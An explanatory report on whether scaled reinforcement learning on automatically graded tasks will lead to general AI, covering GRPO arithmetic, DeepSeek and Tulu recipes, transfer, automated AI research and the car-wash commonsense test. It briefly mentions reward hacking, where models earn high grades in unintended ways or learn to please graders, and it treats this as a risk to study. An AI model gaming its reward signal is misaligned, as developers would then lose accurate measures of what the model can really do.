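# Will scaled training on automatically graded tasks produce general intelligence? Why experts and lay audiences disagree

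## How automatic grading trains a model, and what the dispute is about

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a problem several times, a program grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make answers like the ones that passed more likely. Since 2024, AI developers have used RLVR, mostly on mathematics and programming problems, to build reasoning models, which learn to write out intermediate steps before answering. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of model training in a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quotes.

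Many machine-learning researchers expect that doing more of this training, and extending it to more kinds of work, will produce general intelligence, meaning ability at or above skilled-human level across most intellectual work. They expect transfer, which is improvement on kinds of task that were not in the training, to help. Many people outside the field do not expect this, and neither do a good number of researchers. Part of the disagreement is about what "general" means, but much of it stems from how the grading works and what it requires.

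### From predicting text to graded attempts

A language model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. To train it, software splits a huge body of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the base model behind its R1 reasoning models on 14.8 trillion tokens.

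Helen Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* (2025) classes this as imitation learning, because it pushes the model towards recreating patterns in text that people mostly wrote. Toner works on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and her essay is a clear, short account of the dispute for general readers. Imitation learning favours correct answers only insofar as the text contains them. If most worked solutions in the data are right, the model will tend to write right solutions, but a wrong solution in a confident textbook style is also a good imitation.

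Reinforcement learning on graded attempts puts correctness into the training directly. One round goes roughly like this:

1. The software draws a problem that comes with a known answer or a set of tests.
2. The current model writes several attempts at it, with some randomness, so that they differ. Each attempt contains a stretch of reasoning and a final answer.
3. An automatic grader, which is a program or model that scores an attempt without a human, marks each one. Usually a right answer gets 1 and a wrong answer gets 0.
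4. The software raises the probability of the text in the better attempts and lowers the probability of the text in the worse ones.

The model then moves on to other problems, for thousands of rounds. In the simplest version, no person writes out a solution for the model to copy, and the grader checks only the final answer. The hard part was getting this older idea to work on language models. As Toner notes, the same kind of training was used in the 2010s to build systems that reached and exceeded human level in Atari games, Go and Dota 2.

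### The objective and the update

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI. The quantity that the training tries to make as large as possible is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here *x* is a problem, *y* is an attempt and *r(x,y)* is the grade, so the first term is the average grade over problems and attempts. The second term penalizes the model in training, π_θ, for drifting from a reference model, π_ref, which is normally the model as it stood at the start. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much π_θ's probabilities differ from π_ref's, and β sets how heavily this difference is penalized.

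The penalty exists because a grade covers only part of what people want from a model. *Tulu 3* reports that in the Allen Institute's experiments on school arithmetic problems, runs with a lower β drifted further, and more drift typically went with lower average scores across the whole set of tests. DeepSeek penalized drift much less. It set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, which limits sudden changes more than total change. Some later recipes have no penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which describes a method that trains on mathematics before other subjects, dropped it to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on models that call software tools while solving mathematics problems, also leaves it out.

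The objective fixes the goal but not the size of each adjustment. A grade of 1 means little on a problem that the model nearly always gets right and a lot on one that it nearly always gets wrong, so the software needs some estimate of how well the model should have done. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets the estimate from a second model, usually about as large as the first, which learns to predict the score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the average of the model's own attempts at the same problem serves as the estimate. For a group of *G* attempts, the "advantage" of attempt *i* is

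$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

If the model makes 8 attempts and gets 2 right, the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation, treating the eight attempts as the whole population, is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. Before rounding, the eight scores sum to zero. The software then strengthens the correct attempts and weakens the wrong ones, giving each correct attempt three times the weight of each wrong one. Clipping removes the incentive to push an attempt's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value, which limits how much a single batch can change the model.

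Under this rule, an attempt affects training more when its result is unusual for that problem. If only 1 of 8 attempts is correct, that success scores about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If 7 of 8 are correct, each success scores about +0.38 and the one failure about −2.65.

When all 8 attempts are right, or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the comparison. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses a variant that discards such groups. The model therefore learns only from problems it already solves some of the time. The DeepSeek team acknowledged this dependence on existing ability. The company's base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, which the team said enabled it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select and strengthen. Researchers still disagree about whether this process adds new ability or mainly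 makes existing ability more reliable.

In the basic version, every token in an attempt also receives the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces muddled reasoning that ends in a lucky guess and penalizes good reasoning that slips in the last line. Over millions of attempts, much of this should average out, since sound steps appear more often in attempts that succeed. But the signal is still coarse, and a long task with one grade at the end provides very little information per attempt.

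### Two early recipes

The Allen Institute's 2024 recipe used 29,946 training prompts, a small set by later standards. About a quarter were school word problems, another quarter were competition mathematics, and the remaining half were instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required length or a forbidden keyword. The team trained on these prompts with PPO as the last stage, after the model had learned from examples and preference data. Scores rose on all three kinds of task, but *Tulu 3* cautions that the average across all evaluations was not guaranteed to rise.

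DeepSeek's recipe of January 2025 was the first openly published one that researchers studied widely, and it has two versions. For the first, R1-Zero, the team applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without giving it examples of good reasoning to imitate. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. The model's average score on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer during training, and it began to recheck its work and try alternatives. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became far more common in its reasoning. The reward did not specify these habits, but the updates strengthened them because they raised the grade.

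R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes its performance in writing and open-domain question answering as limited, which the team attributed to the narrow focus of its training. For the second version, R1, the team therefore alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning. They first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with a small extra reward for staying in one language. Next they had the model generate many solutions, kept the good ones, and trained it on those together with other material such as writing. A last round of reinforcement learning covered both reasoning problems and general requests. Rule-based graders still scored mathematics, code and logic. For general requests, where no exact check exists, the team used reward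 models, which are trained on preferences to score answers.

The team used the preference scores in only the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, where a model earns a high grade in a way the designers did not intend.

The intermediate scores give an early look at how training on graded reasoning affects other work. Between the checkpoints before and after the reasoning-only round, the AIME score rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies on ordinary requests, rose from 50.1% to 55.8%, while ArenaHard, a similar test, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The big improvement in general replies came in the final round, which used preference scores and raised AlpacaEval from 62.1% to 87.6%. That looks like weak transfer from reasoning and a strong effect of direct training. However,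 this is one model from early 2025, and some of the late gain may overstate how well the method works, because the team built its preference data with the same prompt format that ArenaHard uses, so the training signal resembled the test.

Both recipes are now dated, and the leading companies do not publish their current ones in as much detail. Published research, at least, still uses the same basic arithmetic. For example, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO*, from May 2026, uses the same group-relative advantage with a rule-based grader.

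### Why mathematics and code came first

Toner says developers train models on mathematics and programming mainly because the work is cheap to grade. A short program can compare a final number with the known answer, a proof checker can confirm a formal proof, and a test suite can check whether code works. Toner also mentions that both fields reward step-by-step thinking, that people find them impressive, and that code sells.

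R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each using 32 problems with 16 attempts apiece, for a total of about 5.3 million graded attempts. If a person spent five minutes grading each one, the work would take more than 200 working years. Even five minutes is optimistic, because an attempt could run to tens of thousands of tokens of competition mathematics, and few people are qualified to grade it. With an automatic grader, the limit on training becomes computing power, which the companies can buy.

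Even in these fields, automatic grading takes work to set up. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its data because their correctness was hard to determine, and used only problems whose answer is a number, an expression or an equation. The original tests for several thousand programming problems were not public, so the team had a model write tests, discarded those that correct programs failed, and kept those that caught faulty programs. DeepSeek did comparatively little reinforcement learning on ordinary software engineering because each evaluation took so long to run.

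Karpathy states the general requirements in another passage that Willison (2025) quotes. The system must be able to start a fresh attempt, make a great many attempts, and have an automated process reward each one. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, goes further in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He proposes a law that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He bases this on the record of deep learning, in which people could optimise almost anything they could measure. The law seems a fair summary of that record, but its second half is a forecast and does not cover tasks that are hard to verify, where most of the disagreement lies.

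Toner argues that the method suits tasks whose results are easy to check, although people often describe it as suited to questions with a definite right answer. Whether a certain reaction pathway will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but a chemist has to run a laboratory experiment to find it, and nobody can do that millions of times to train a model. A request for a poem that satisfies a list of specific constraints has no single correct answer, but it is the better candidate for this kind of training because checking a poem against the list is fairly easy. Half of the Tülu 3 data, the first training set to carry the RLVR name, consisted of constrained instructions like this one, which have no unique right answers.

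A program can easily confirm that every word in the poem begins with the right letter, but that check doesn't measure whether the poem is any good.

### Toner's two questions

The DeepSeek team ended its report by claiming that machines trained this way are poised to surpass people at any task that a grader can evaluate effectively, however complex. It called scaling pure reinforcement learning an open challenge for tasks where a reliable grader is hard to build, such as writing. Whether strong mathematics leads to broad ability therefore depends on two questions that Toner raised in April 2025: where else, beyond mathematics and coding, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and how far gains in the graded areas will spill over into everything else.

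The two routes can partly substitute for each other. If developers find good graders for law, management and laboratory science, they can train models on those fields directly and need little transfer. If transfer is strong, they can keep scaling training on mathematics and code, and the skills will carry over to other fields. Toner thought fast progress would continue only if at least one route worked quite well. She thought both had clearly had some success already, and she expected an intermediate outcome, with a modest number of new graded areas and useful spillover from them.

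It can be hard to tell which route led to a given success. Toner's example is Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes up what it finds. OpenAI said it had trained the system by reinforcement learning on new browsing tasks. Perhaps the company had found a way to grade web research at scale, which would bear on her first question. Or perhaps a little training was enough because the underlying model had picked up general habits from mathematics and code, which would bear on the second. Toner could not say which, and outsiders face the same ambiguity with most claims of transfer in commercial systems, because companies disclose so little about their training data.

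Toner also wrote that many people in machine learning expect that some mix of more mathematics and code, new graded areas and spillover might be enough to create AI that is "extremely intelligent across the board". The less technical people she talks to are far more sceptical. She thought this was partly because they don't know how far automatic grading has come or how much spillover researchers have already seen.

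This is one observer's impression from her own conversations in one period, and she does not say how many people were in either group. She cites published examples for the hopeful view but does not name the sceptics, so a reader cannot tell how good their reasons were. Her explanation is also partial, as she acknowledges with the words "often in part", since a person may know the evidence and still doubt that it extends as far as the hopeful suppose. Karpathy describes a similar gap in a post that Willison quotes, between people who watch a free voice assistant fumble simple questions and people who pay for a coding agent that can restructure a whole code base in an hour. These are only two observers, both close to the industry, so surveys are a better guide to who believes what.

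The underlying questions were still open a year later. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that publishes widely on AI, lists the gap between clean tasks and messy real-world ones among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting general AI.

### What would count as general intelligence

Two people can agree on every fact above and still give different answers, because they have set the bar in different places.

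Under this report's working definition, a system is generally intelligent if it performs at or above skilled-human level across most intellectual work. It could therefore be poor at comedy and at reading a tense meeting and still qualify. The dispute is then about how much intellectual work can be graded automatically, how much more a system can learn through transfer, and whether the total counts as "most." That total depends on whether work is measured by hours or by kinds of task, since a few very common occupations could account for a large share of the hours.

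Toner's phrase "extremely intelligent across the board" sets a higher standard for both level and breadth. A system must be better than skilled humans, and one lasting weakness in an important area is enough to disqualify it. Whether a system meets this definition therefore depends on the areas that are hardest to grade, and superhuman mathematics matters little unless the skill transfers to them. A sceptic who uses this definition can reasonably accept every benchmark result a researcher produces and remain unconvinced.

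A reader who replied to Toner's essay proposed defining general intelligence instead as the ability to learn, measured by how well a system gains new knowledge through exploration and experiment. Research and development consists largely of this. Under this definition, general intelligence depends almost entirely on transfer, meaning how well the system does in a field for which nobody has trained it, so building a grader for each new field would not settle the question. The reader was unsure how widely the ability to learn carries over between fields, noting that able people and good research organisations tend to be good at several things, but that judgement at the frontier of a field seems to come only from long work in that field. The reader added that AI could transform a great deal through stored knowledge and trained skill alone, without meeting this definition.

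## The case that scaled, automatically graded training leads to general capability

People who expect general intelligence to come out of this training seldom lay the argument out step by step. Pieced together from their writing, it has three premises:

1. If a computer can grade attempts at a task cheaply, enough training will take a model to expert level at that task and then beyond it.
2. Skill at gradable tasks opens the way, directly or indirectly, to most other intellectual work.
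3. Developers can keep adding computing power and training tasks until that happens.

If all three hold, the result is general intelligence. Most of the disagreement is about how skill at gradable tasks could open the way to everything else. Supporters describe four routes:

- On the grading route, developers build automatic graders for most valuable work and train models on all of it.
- On the transfer route, they keep training on mathematics and code, and the skills carry over.
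- On the small-dataset route, the skills carry over only partly, and a modest set of hand-made examples finishes the job in each field.
- On the AI-research route, developers automate AI research, which is largely code and experiment, and the faster research solves whatever is left.

Few writers hold to just one of these.

### Why graded training might pass human level

Training a model to predict text moves it towards the level of the people who wrote the text, whereas grading by a rule or a test rewards any attempt that works, including one that no person has thought of. Toner gives the example of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its opponent improved whenever it did, so it kept improving past human level.

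Silver and Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, generalise from cases like this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They think AI developers have nearly exhausted the human data that can still improve a strong model, and that human judgement also limits what a model can learn. If an expert scores a plan by reading it, the model gets no credit for a strategy that is better than the expert realises. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a system that writes formal mathematical proofs. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

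Go is an unusually easy case, though, because the game supplies a perfect grader and an endless stock of opponents at the right level. In other domains, somebody has to find problems of the right difficulty, since with the usual training method a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the optimists' answer before reasoning models existed. In Patel (2023), *Will scaling work?*, an invented believer tells an invented sceptic that a model only has to succeed occasionally. The believer argues that training raises a success rate of 1 in 100 to 10 in 100 and then 90 in 100, after which developers move on to longer tasks.

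The arithmetic of group-relative training supports this up to a point. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, only about 8% of groups of 8 attempts contain a success, so most of the computing power is wasted. Groups of 64 contain one about 47% of the time. Once the success rate reaches 10%, even groups of 8 contain one 57% of the time. Learning therefore speeds up once it starts, but it needs problems at every level of difficulty, and some fields may have few intermediate ones.

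### Grading most valuable work

Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" to mean that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and a moment to check. A team of engineers needs years to build a site like Instagram, but any visitor can quickly see whether it works. In other cases the asymmetry disappears or reverses. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it helps people would take years.

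An answer key or a thorough set of tests can make a task easier to check than to solve, even if it wasn't before. Someone writes it once, and software can reuse it millions of times. This is the main reason to think that more fields can become automatically gradable.

Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, solutions can be checked in seconds, many can be checked at once, the score closely tracks quality, and the score can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. He expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes and scores many candidate solutions to a single problem, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. When the aim is to solve one valuable problem once, the skill doesn't need to transfer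 to other problems.

Wei supports his law partly by pointing out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. He also notes that a benchmark would be unlikely to become popular without meeting the first four of his conditions. The benchmark record therefore comes almost entirely from tasks that are easy to check, and it is weak evidence about other tasks. Wei predicts a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at checkable tasks, so he supports the premise about gradable tasks more than he forecasts general intelligence. Similarly, Karpathy calls verifiability the most predictive feature of what neural networks can learn to do well.

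Getting from a jagged edge to general intelligence requires grading work that fails some of Wei's conditions. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) expect models to do this grading. They describe models improving through iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means using far more computing power on a question, by letting the model think longer or running many copies and keeping the best answers. Distillation then trains a new model to produce answers of that quality quickly, and the cycle repeats with the better model. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, improved this way, using a search through possible moves for amplification.

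Keeping the best answers requires some way to tell which ones are best, which is why the method has worked mainly in mathematics and code. *AI 2027* extends it beyond checkable work by supposing that, in early 2027, models become "sufficiently good at verifying more subjective things", such as the quality of a work product, and the cycle spreads to many other tasks. The passage cites no experiment in support of this step, but the step isn't absurd. Toner points out that people often judge work they could not have done themselves. She calls herself a terrible designer, but she can tell a high-quality logo from an amateur one. Whether a model judge is good enough has to be tested field by field.

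Silver and Sutton propose rewarding agents for the consequences of their actions instead of opinions about them. An agent that helps people learn Spanish would be rewarded based on exam results, and one that designs materials based on the materials' measured strength. They call these grounded rewards. To keep such an agent useful, a neural network would translate a person's broad aim, such as getting fitter, into a mix of signals like heart rate, sleep and steps. The person's reported satisfaction would correct the mix over time. Silver and Sutton think today's technology is already a strong enough base for this, given the right algorithms.

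If it works, far more of the world becomes gradable. But many of the signals are slow or noisy. Exam results, one of their examples, can take months to arrive. Another example is atmospheric carbon dioxide, and nobody could pick out the effect of one agent's decision in that measurement. Those signals fail Wei's conditions on speed and noise, so an agent can't use them to learn from millions of attempts unless someone builds a good simulator. Sutton also doesn't simply endorse scaling today's language models. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he said that models trained on human text and images still can't generate new knowledge through experience, as an infant does when examining its toys.

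### Relying on transfer

Strong transfer would make most of these graders unnecessary. *Why reasoning models will generalize*, a January 2025 essay in the Interconnects newsletter, argues that such transfer will occur. Its author, Nathan Lambert, writes the newsletter and has led post-training (the stages of training that follow text prediction) at the Allen Institute for AI.

Lambert assumes that writing out intermediate steps suits the way language models work. A model produces one token at a time, so writing more tokens lets it use more computation on a hard question. The written steps also store partial results that the model can read later. Neither advantage is specific to mathematics. In practical terms, he suggests, the training teaches a model to use more computation on harder problems, which should help with almost any task.

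Toner adds that models seem to have picked up two habits from graded mathematics and code. They sometimes notice a mistake, go back and try again, and they split a problem into parts, solve each one and combine the results. A lawyer who has misread a clause needs these habits as much as a programmer with a failing test does. But the model still has to recognize when something has gone wrong. A contradiction in algebra often shows up on the page, while a flaw in a negotiation plan may not show up until the other side has walked out.

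The idea is older than reasoning models. Toner's examples of the optimistic view include a 2019 paper in which Christian Szegedy argued for autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a language that a proof checker can read. He thought it was a promising path to general-purpose reasoning "in all domains of mathematics and computer science". Extending that reasoning to law or management is a further step, and early support for it came from models trained by ordinary text prediction. Toner cites a 2022 finding that models trained on code consistently beat text models at reasoning problems, even ones stated in natural language.

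Lambert's evidence is suggestive but hard to interpret. He notes that DeepSeek's R1 ranked near the top of a leaderboard for creative writing and humour. But R1's last round of training included general requests scored by a reward model, so we can't tell from the ranking how much of that skill came from training on mathematics. He also cites OpenAI's safety work, in which a reasoning model handled unfamiliar safety cases well. But OpenAI had used a language model to check answers against its safety policies during training, so the result is as much evidence that graded training works in a new field as that skills transfer from other fields. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier studies more broadly for testing such models in the same fields they were trained in.

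Lambert's forecast for the three years to January 2028 is also weaker than it may seem. He expected reasoning models to be superhuman in checkable fields such as code and mathematics, and well above existing language models in many fields that are not necessarily checkable. Because he compares the models with people in the checkable fields but with older models elsewhere, every part of the forecast could come true without any system reaching skilled-human level across most intellectual work.

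### Finishing each field with a small dataset

Toner herself guesses that grading and transfer will both partly succeed. Graders would cover only a small proportion of what people want AI to do, but models trained with them would generalise well enough that small, hand-made datasets, perhaps hundreds or thousands of examples per field, could bring excellent performance in many more fields.

She doesn't know how wide a range of tasks one dataset would cover. In the good case, a single dataset is enough to train a model to be a personal assistant or to manage an online business, but in the poor case, the model needs separate datasets for booking a flight, scheduling a meeting and briefing someone on their day.

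The difference greatly affects cost. Suppose a dataset takes 1,000 examples and each one takes an expert five hours at $100 an hour, the rate that Kokotajlo and colleagues assume for people who record themselves doing long tasks. One dataset then costs $500,000, and datasets for a thousand fields cost $500 million, which a large AI company could afford. If every field splits into 50 narrower tasks, the total rises to $25 billion, and someone has to keep 50,000 datasets up to date. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the breadth of transfer matters even to someone who doesn't expect transfer to be enough on its own.

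This is the most modest of the routes and probably the easiest to believe, since neither grading nor transfer has to work extremely well. DeepSeek's recipe is a small precedent. A few thousand examples of readable reasoning helped clean up R1-Zero's mixed-language answers, but teaching a model a profession is a much bigger job than changing its style. The route also brings back the human ceiling if the examples are experts' demonstrations, because a model that learns from them is mostly learning to match the experts. That would be enough to reach skilled-human level, but it would not by itself make a system "extremely intelligent across the board".

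### Automating AI research

Kokotajlo and colleagues put the most weight on using AI to speed up AI research. In their scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain concentrates on this skill to beat its Chinese and American rivals. Its models become good at AI research partly because it is easy to give automatic feedback on code. The first model makes algorithmic progress 50% faster, and the second triples its pace. By March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of a third model, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed.

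In the scenario, even that workforce only quadruples the rate of algorithmic progress, because other parts of research slow it down. AI 2027 attributes about half of past progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power, so it estimates that this roughly doubles the overall rate of progress. The workforce still lacks research taste, meaning good judgement about what to study and which experiments to run, which is hard to train because feedback takes longer and data is scarcer. OpenBrain has its automated coders build training environments for this skill, in which about a thousand copies of the model work together on a research challenge and earn a higher score for a more impressive result. Those scores require some way to judge how impressive a result is, so at this point the AI-research route depends on the grading route.

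Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. This share doesn't measure how fast the research moves. The overall pace may change much less than the share does if Claude leads the tasks that are easiest to hand over and the rest still waits on a few senior researchers or available chips.

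Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look at speed directly. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and most of his co-authors are at universities. They ask when progress would accelerate by itself, with no growth in staff or computing power. In their basic model this happens when

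$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. *Ȧ* is the rate at which researchers add to it, and *C* is the capability of the AI. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. The first term measures how past discoveries affect the ease of making new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The product is new, and measures the feedback from better algorithms making AI more capable, which then helps it find better algorithms. If the total is below 1, growth slows unless the company keeps adding people or chips.

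They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on reported gains among AI engineers, they roughly estimate that the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9%. They stress that both numbers are very uncertain, and they think the effect has been growing, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. The calculation also leaves out another feedback loop, in which better AI earns revenue that buys more chips.

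Acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose two processes each account for half the computation used in training, and AI learns to do one of them with a hundredth of the computation. The total falls to 50.5% of its original level, so efficiency slightly less than doubles, and further work on that process gains almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making trained models run faster, and less with designing new architectures, where checking takes more.

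Even a lasting acceleration might not lead to general intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Gains in the narrow capabilities can speed up further gains in them while the broad ones lag, for instance because data for the broad ones is scarce. They find it plausible that such a narrow acceleration would extend across easily checked tasks, including much of mathematics and coding. They also allow that the gains could eventually spread to work that is harder to check.

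A supporter can reply that automated researchers would look for what is missing, such as a way to learn from a few examples or from slow feedback. The model allows for such a discovery. But researchers would need a measure of judgement to tell whether a new method improves it, and the original difficulty was that they lack one.

### The record of earlier doubts

Optimists are confident partly because they have seen sceptics get things wrong. In 2023, Patel's invented sceptic objected that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could improve a language model's underlying abilities. Almost all the researchers Patel talked to at the big AI companies were confident they could make self-play work, though they wouldn't tell him how. OpenAI released its first reasoning model nine months later. The researchers were right about the results, although people still dispute whether the training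 adds abilities or brings out latent ones.

AI researchers have also shortened their forecasts. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes a 2022 survey in which they expected models to write simple Python code in about 2027. A year later they said 2025, and models could do it by 2024 at the latest. Between 2022 and 2023, their median date for machines that can do every task better or more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier.

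This record is some evidence for the optimists, but they have been wrong too. 80,000 Hours judges that the leaders of AI companies have historically been too optimistic. Kokotajlo and colleagues postponed their median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half within months of publishing it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for general AI slipped by two years between February 2025 and February 2026. Several of the failed doubts were also about scaled-up text prediction, which learns from writing about every subject. Graded training uses a much narrower range of tasks, so optimists need separate evidence that it can surprise sceptics in ungraded fields. Patel himself put the chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would lead to general intelligence by 2040 at 70%.

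### What each route needs

| Route | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | Automatic graders for most valuable work are cheap, fast and close to real quality | Models learn to please the graders, or real results arrive too slowly to train on |
| Transfer | Habits from mathematics and code help in fields with little or no training of their own | The habits carry over, but the knowledge and judgement needed to use them do not |
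| Small datasets | A few thousand examples cover a broad field | Every narrow task needs its own examples, and the cost grows too large |
| AI research | Faster research continues long enough to find what current methods lack | Computing power or research taste holds it back, or the gains stay narrow |

Because these routes can fail in different ways, evidence against one may not weaken another. An experiment that found no transfer at all would refute the transfer route and badly weaken the small-dataset route, but it would not affect the grading route. If models proved to be poor judges, that would weaken the grading route but not the case for strong transfer.

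The routes are not fully independent, however. If each of the four had a 30% chance of success, the probability that at least one worked would be about 76% if their chances were unrelated, and 30% if they all succeeded or failed together. The probability is presumably between these figures, because three of the routes become easier if models can reliably recognise good work in fields that have no answer key, and even the transfer route needs a model that can detect its own mistakes.

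## The case for doubt, as lay people and as specialists make it

Most doubters accept that graded training has made models very good at mathematics and programming, but they question whether that skill will extend to most other intellectual work. Lay people and specialists often have the same doubts for different reasons. Lay people usually argue from mistakes they have seen chatbots make and from the motives of the companies that sell them, while specialists argue from how the models learn.

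### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all said to walk, which would have left the car at home. The post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a paper that looks for a way to fix the error. One theme of the comments was the frame problem, an old puzzle about how a machine can tell which unstated facts matter.

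The simpler, popular reading was that a system that wins mathematics contests but can't work out that a car wash needs a car is unlikely to replace people soon. MotorBiscuit's *The viral car wash test is exposing a hilarious blind spot* drew roughly that conclusion about jobs. Punto Informatico's *Chatbot in crisi* (2026), from an Italian technology site, makes a better argument. It argues that language models learn from text that describes the world, and nobody writes articles about bringing the car to the car wash, because everyone knows to do it. If that's right, the most widely shared knowledge is the least likely to appear in the training data. More training on mathematics wouldn't supply it, since a competition problem normally states every fact the solver needs.

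For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (2026), Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. Five models answered correctly every time, 15 sometimes, and 33 never. Wunderlich's company, Opper, sells tools that give models better context, which is the remedy the post recommends, but it also published the data from every run. A survey firm asked 10,000 people the same question, and only 71.5% said to drive. Some of them were probably tapping a button without thinking, but the result still makes the question a poor way to tell people from machines.

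In the models' defence, they may do better when they can reason at length before answering, and Wunderlich's results partly support this. One version of Grok 4.1, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. Wunderlich also used each provider's default settings, which may have held some models back.

A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar once correctly chose driving to the car wash, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether a model changes its answer when the hidden requirement is removed. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash doesn't need the car there and should walk. A model that still answers "drive" has only learned to give the safer answer.

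The researchers wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by one small edit, and had people check them. The five strongest models missed an applicable requirement at most 4% of the time, and more often acted on one that didn't apply. Claude Opus 4.6 made the cautious choice every time that choice was correct, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't, compared with about 10% for the human raters. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the raters overall. The main remaining weakness was questions where an object, like the car, has to be at the destination. In a broader test, 14 models averaged 61.5% on these questions and at least 81.7% on every other type. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, scored 57.8% on them, so reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem.

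Li and colleagues also measured how strongly seven openly available models preferred walking as the distance rose from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that properly accounted for the need for the car would prefer driving at every distance. But the preference for walking faded gradually, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and the need for the car only made the models favour driving more across the whole range. Six of the seven wrongly preferred walking for the short trip and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

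So the models seem to give the requirement some weight, but not enough. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using 1,145 trap questions, such as one about a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models avoided 54.8% of the traps. That score doesn't show how often models fail in everyday use, because the team kept questions that a strong model had already got wrong. Models that had gone along with a bad plan could often state the relevant fact when the researchers asked about it without the misleading task. GLM-5.1 noticed the trap but went along with the plan anyway on 44% of all questions.

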